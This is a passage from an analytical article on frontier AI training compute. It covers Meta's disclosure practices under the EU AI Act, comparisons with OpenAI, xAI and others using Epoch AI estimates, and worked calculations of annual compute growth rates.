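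| A summary of the training content and a list of systemic-risk models | The public |

So the Act can require Meta to tell the AI Office how many FLOP it used to train a model, but it doesn't require Meta to tell anyone else. Readers couldn't work out that number from the public summary either, because the Commission's template asks for the amount of text only in broad bands. The 405B, Scout and Maverick would all fall into the highest band, which is more than 10 trillion tokens.

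Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act exempts open-source models from some of the documentation duties, but only if their license is genuinely open and they don't pose systemic risk. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a copy of Muse Spark Open on Hugging Face, lists a "muse-model-license", so even if the model were below the threshold, the exemption would depend on the terms of that license.

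These duties began to apply in August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older models, including the 405B, into compliance. Meta published the 405B's compute total about a week before the Act came into force, when no European rule required the company to disclose it, even to the regulator.

The Commission also offers a voluntary code of practice, which gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in the summer of 2025, but Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show this in some other way, and the Commission has warned that companies outside the code may get more requests for information. Signing would probably not have made Meta's compute totals public, because the code's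 documentation form is meant for regulators and business customers.

Competition is a simpler explanation than the threshold for why Meta would stop publishing compute totals. Rivals can learn from a detailed account of a training run, and Meta no longer releases all its best models for anyone to download. By publishing a figure above 10^25, Meta would admit that the stricter rules apply, but it has to notify the Commission whether or not it tells the public, so withholding the total gains it little with regulators.

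### How Meta compares with other developers

Like Meta, the other leading American developers now usually don't disclose training compute, so Epoch AI has to estimate it for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, shows a wider decline. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the least disclosed subjects. Meta fell from 60 to 31, below IBM's 95 but above xAI's 14. The index changed some questions between editions, so part of the fall may be due to a harder test. It also covers many subjects besides compute, and the 2025 edition came out before Muse Spark.

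DeepSeek-V3 is a closer comparison for Meta's latest open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, because the two are similar in size. DeepSeek published its model's parameter counts, number of training tokens and GPU-hours, so anyone can calculate the pre-training compute and check it against the GPU-hours, as with the 405B. For Muse Spark Open, readers have only the parameter count and have to guess the training tokens and GPU-hours.

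## Do the two runs show that compute growth slowed after GPT-4?

The two runs show that compute growth slowed at Meta, but not that it slowed across the industry. From GPT-4 through the 405B to Behemoth, training compute rose about 1.55-fold a year. Elsewhere, the compute used in the largest known run grew about fivefold a year until February 2025. Outsiders have too few figures to be sure how fast it has grown since, but the available evidence suggests less than fivefold a year.

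### Meta's growth rates

The gaps between releases differ in length, so a fair comparison needs annual rates:

annual growth = (later compute / earlier compute)^(1 / years between releases)

OpenAI released GPT-4 1.36 years before Meta released the 405B, which gives

(3.8×10^25 / 2.1×10^25)^(1/1.36) ≈ 1.55

The other rows use the same calculation, with the usual 5.2×10^25 FLOP for Behemoth:

| From | To | Years | Growth in compute | Growth per year |
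|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | 405B (July 2024) | 1.02 | 50-fold | 47-fold |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 405B (July 2024) | 1.36 | 1.8-fold | 1.55-fold |
| 405B (July 2024) | Behemoth preview (April 2025) | 0.70 | 1.36-fold | 1.56-fold |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Grok-3 (February 2025) | 1.93 | 22-fold | 4.9-fold |

Rounding GPT-4 to 2×10^25 FLOP makes the 405B 1.9 times as large and Grok-3 23 times as large, but barely changes the annual rates.

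Most of the 50-fold jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 405B came from Meta catching up with GPT-4. Dividing the 405B's total by 50 gives about 7.6×10^23 FLOP for the largest Llama 2 model. That is one twenty-eighth of GPT-4's estimated compute, even though Meta released the model four months after GPT-4. Catching up therefore accounts for a factor of 28, and passing GPT-4 accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. A series that starts with Llama 2 shows a dramatic slowdown in 2025, but much of that slowdown occurs because Meta had already caught up.

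Language models as a whole followed a similar pattern. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute for notable language models had grown by up to ninefold a year since 2017. Growth for the largest ones slowed to about fivefold a year after mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest AI models of other kinds.

Measuring by release dates makes growth after GPT-4 look a little faster than it was. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022, seven months before its release. From then until the 405B's release, compute grew about 1.4-fold a year. Meta was still training Behemoth when it previewed the model. If training finished in July 2025, around the time the New York Times reported that it had, compute also grew about 1.4-fold a year from the 405B to Behemoth.

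### The largest runs elsewhere

In *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval fourfold to sixfold), or doubled every 5.2 months. In related work, Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that was among the five with the most training compute when it was released. Both of Meta's runs probably qualify.

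Growth of fivefold a year from GPT-4 would have taken training compute to 1.9×10^26 FLOP by July 2024 and 5.8×10^26 by April 2025. The 405B used a fifth of the first figure, and Behemoth used about an eleventh of the second. Even the run Meta had planned, with ten times the 405B's compute, would have reached only two thirds of the April 2025 figure. Grok-3, with an estimated 4.6×10^26 FLOP, was almost exactly on the trend line.

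But the record didn't rise smoothly. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models gives 5.0×10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. That is more compute than the 405B used and about the same as Behemoth. No model with an estimate in the list exceeded it until Grok-3, which used nine times as much 14 months later. Anyone who fitted a trend in January 2025 could have concluded that growth had stopped. Meta trained and released the 405B during this lull, so its position below the line was normal for the time.

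The trend depends heavily on a few uncertain estimates, such as the one for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI has published two figures for that model's training compute, 6.4×10^25 FLOP in the mid-2025 list and 3.8×10^26 elsewhere. OpenAI's compute grew 1.8-fold a year after GPT-4 if the lower figure is right, which is not much faster than Meta's, but 4.4-fold a year if the higher one is, which is close to the industry trend.

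The higher figure for GPT-4.5 is more plausible. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that xAI's Grok-4 cost around $500 million to train and that GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less. Epoch AI also estimates that Grok-4 used about 5×10^26 FLOP, so a similar cost for GPT-4.5 fits 3.8×10^26 much better than 6.4×10^25. If the higher figure is right, two developers had made runs near the trend line by the time Meta previewed Behemoth.

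### Did growth slow across the industry?

Compute growth did slow after GPT-4 for the best models, as opposed to the largest runs. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, took less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2025).

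Epoch AI says Behemoth used more than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, but its own estimate gives a ratio of only 2.5. To reach three, Meta would have needed about 36 trillion training tokens. That is possible, but the usual estimate assumes fewer tokens.

GPT-5 is the clearest case of slower compute growth. Earlier generations of GPT each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch's comparison covers the whole final training run, including reinforcement learning, so the drop doesn't come from counting only pre-training.

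The largest known runs also grew more slowly after Grok-3. Grok-4, released in July 2025, used only about 9% more compute than Grok-3 by Epoch AI's estimates. On the fivefold trend, a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have appeared in about January 2026, but no model is known to have reached that level. A summary of Epoch AI's research that includes data from July 2026 lists Grok-4 as the largest known run. Parts of the summary may be out of date, because its capacity figure for the largest AI data center is less than half the November one.

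Epoch AI can still report fivefold growth because its trend has one slope for the whole period since 2020, so a slowdown in the last year or two would hardly change it. Epoch AI also says that the trend among the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At fivefold a year, that rise takes 5.7 years, from the start of 2020 to about September 2025. By November 2026, growth at that rate would have reached about 60,000-fold. "About 10,000" may be a loose rounding, but it suggests that the fit includes few models from 2026.

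Chip sales give another reason to expect slower growth. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. For the compute used in one run to grow faster than that, the developer has to use a larger share of the available chips or train for longer. Epoch AI found that longer training accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. On a logarithmic scale, a third of fivefold annual growth is 1.7-fold a year. Together with 2.5-fold growth in chip computing power, that would let training compute grow about 4.3-fold a year. Growth would drop toward 2.5-fold once developers could no longer lengthen their runs, unless they gave each run a larger share of their chips.

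### Did Meta alone fall behind?

Meta fell behind the largest runs, since xAI used about three times as many GPUs for Grok-3 as Meta used for Behemoth. But each company had a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, so the difference came from how Meta used its hardware rather than from a limit on what the industry could build.

A shortage of chips is a poor explanation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025. It counts other chips by the number of H100s that would match them:

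| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Meta had the least total computing power of the developers compared, but it made the largest known runs. Behemoth's 32,768 GPUs would have been about 3% of the computing power that Meta's lab used by the end of that year. A developer's total computing power is therefore a poor guide to the size of its largest run.

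Meta used less compute than xAI, and probably less than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, but its compute was typical for a leading model. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model of early 2025, took about 3.4×10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26. The central estimate is slightly less than the 405B's compute and a third less than Behemoth's.

### Did the compute go into other work?

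The best evidence that growth in training compute slowed after GPT-4 comes from OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power rose 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, or about fourfold a year, so it clearly had enough chips for a training run the size of GPT-5's. Yet GPT-5, the flagship it released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than the model it had released six months earlier.

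In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power to answer users and the other half for research and development. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went into experiments. It also looked at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they prepared to go public. At all three companies, final training runs accounted for less than half of the spending on research compute. A developer can therefore expand its research several times over without making its largest run bigger.

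Developers also found that extra compute was more useful in post-training than in pre-training. According to Epoch AI, most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From around September 2024, new reinforcement-learning methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now achieve what once took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

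OpenAI could in principle have produced a better model by applying the same methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, post-training data and compute for the necessary experiments, which take longer on a large model. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also describes a hardware limit. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them for a run of 10^27 FLOP. He thought that using that many for months would be "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also had to serve its users and test new methods.

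These are reasons for a pause in pre-training growth, not a permanent halt. One estimate that Epoch AI cites has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months, and further growth would become expensive. In 2025 Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You didn't expect a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

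The explanation fits Behemoth less well than it fits GPT-5. Meta planned to scale up pre-training tenfold, and it isn't known to have dropped that plan because reinforcement learning was a better use of compute. Muse Spark 1.2 is a better example of the shift toward reinforcement learning, since it almost certainly took less pre-training compute than Llama 3.1 405B.

### Did developers stop publishing their largest runs?

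AI labs have mostly stopped publishing training compute figures, and some never published them. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models thought to have taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Eight of them have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI rates nine of the estimates as high-precision, including two for Meta's models and two for xAI's, but none for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

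The gap in published compute totals has continued in 2026. In September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the top scorers on the Epoch Capabilities Index. As far as outsiders know, neither these three models nor Meta's Muse models have a published compute total. The most capable 2026 models are therefore the hardest to place on the trend. Epoch AI has estimated compute for the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but at about 10^25 FLOP it is far from the largest model.

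GPT-6 Astra ought to be an important point in the series. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the European Union, says the model isn't a modification of an earlier one, so it involved a new run. But the summary gives the amount of text only as "more than 10 trillion tokens". Brockman told Stratechery that Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs and declined to discuss the architecture.

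PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) gives the figure as 100,000 GPUs in its headline but 100,000 server racks in its text. The text must be wrong, because each rack holds 72 GPUs, and the resulting 7.2 million GPUs would far exceed OpenAI's whole fleet.

The GPU count allows a rough guess. Astra's Blackwell chips have a BF16 peak about 2.5 times the H100's. If 100,000 of them ran at 40% of that peak for 90 days, they would perform

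100,000 × (1.0×10^15) × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 7.8×10^26 FLOP

or 37 times GPT-4's estimated compute. Over the three and a half years between the two releases, that is growth of about 2.8-fold a year. The fivefold trend would have reached 5.6×10^27 by then, seven times as much. Twice the speed and twice the duration would still leave Astra at a little over half of that. The guess favors a slowdown, but OpenAI has confirmed only the minimum number of GPUs.

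The hardware now exists for a much larger run, and someone could have made one without publishing its size. The largest known data center has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, which at 400 TFLOP/s each would perform 4.7×10^27 FLOP in 90 days. A run on the trend line would occupy the whole site for more than three months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) argues that the public probably knows of the largest models at any given time, but people can know that a model exists without knowing how much compute it used.

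Missing compute figures can bias the trend in either direction. Developers of open models disclose more and often train smaller models, which makes growth look slower. But a company that wants attention for its huge cluster has a reason to publicize its largest run, which has the opposite effect. The gaps aren't new. Epoch AI had compute values for only 44 of 70 notable base models from 2023.

When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from benchmark scores, using models with known compute as a guide. Meta disclosed enough for the Llama 3 family to be part of that guide. When Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out the 405B, it estimated that model's compute at 2.6×10^25 FLOP instead of 3.8×10^25. Across all its tests, the average error was a factor of 2.2. The figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from this method, so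 comparing them with the 405B isn't a fully independent test of which model used more compute.

### How much can a line through Meta's points show?

Two points always fit a line exactly, so they leave nothing from which to judge the error. Adding GPT-4 makes three, but it brings in another developer and a much less certain figure. The next table shows the annual growth from a least-squares fit to the logarithm of compute. Each fit includes the 405B, one of two starting points and one of four choices for Behemoth:

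| Behemoth in the fit | Starting from GPT-4 | Starting from Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1.55-fold | 47-fold |
| Usual estimate, 5.2×10^25 FLOP | 1.55-fold | 13-fold |
| Top of the range, 10^26 FLOP | 2.0-fold | 18-fold |
| Planned tenfold run, 3.8×10^26 FLOP | 3.6-fold | 38-fold |

If the trend starts from GPT-4, leaving out Behemoth barely changes the growth rate, because the three points happen to lie almost exactly on a line. A statistics program would report a tiny error for that fit, which would be badly misleading. The planned tenfold run would have more than doubled the rate, so the apparent slowdown depends heavily on one decision by Meta. Starting from Llama 2 changes the result even more, and even the planned run would then have looked like a slowdown.

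The growth rate also depends on the estimate for GPT-4. If OpenAI used half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, compute grew 2.6-fold a year from GPT-4 to the 405B. If it used twice as much, compute fell by 7% a year. Growth would have been fivefold a year only if GPT-4 took 4.3×10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the estimate. That is within Epoch AI's very wide interval for speculative estimates, but it is hard to reconcile with the reported 25,000 A100s, which would have needed only about 19 days at a third of their peak rate.
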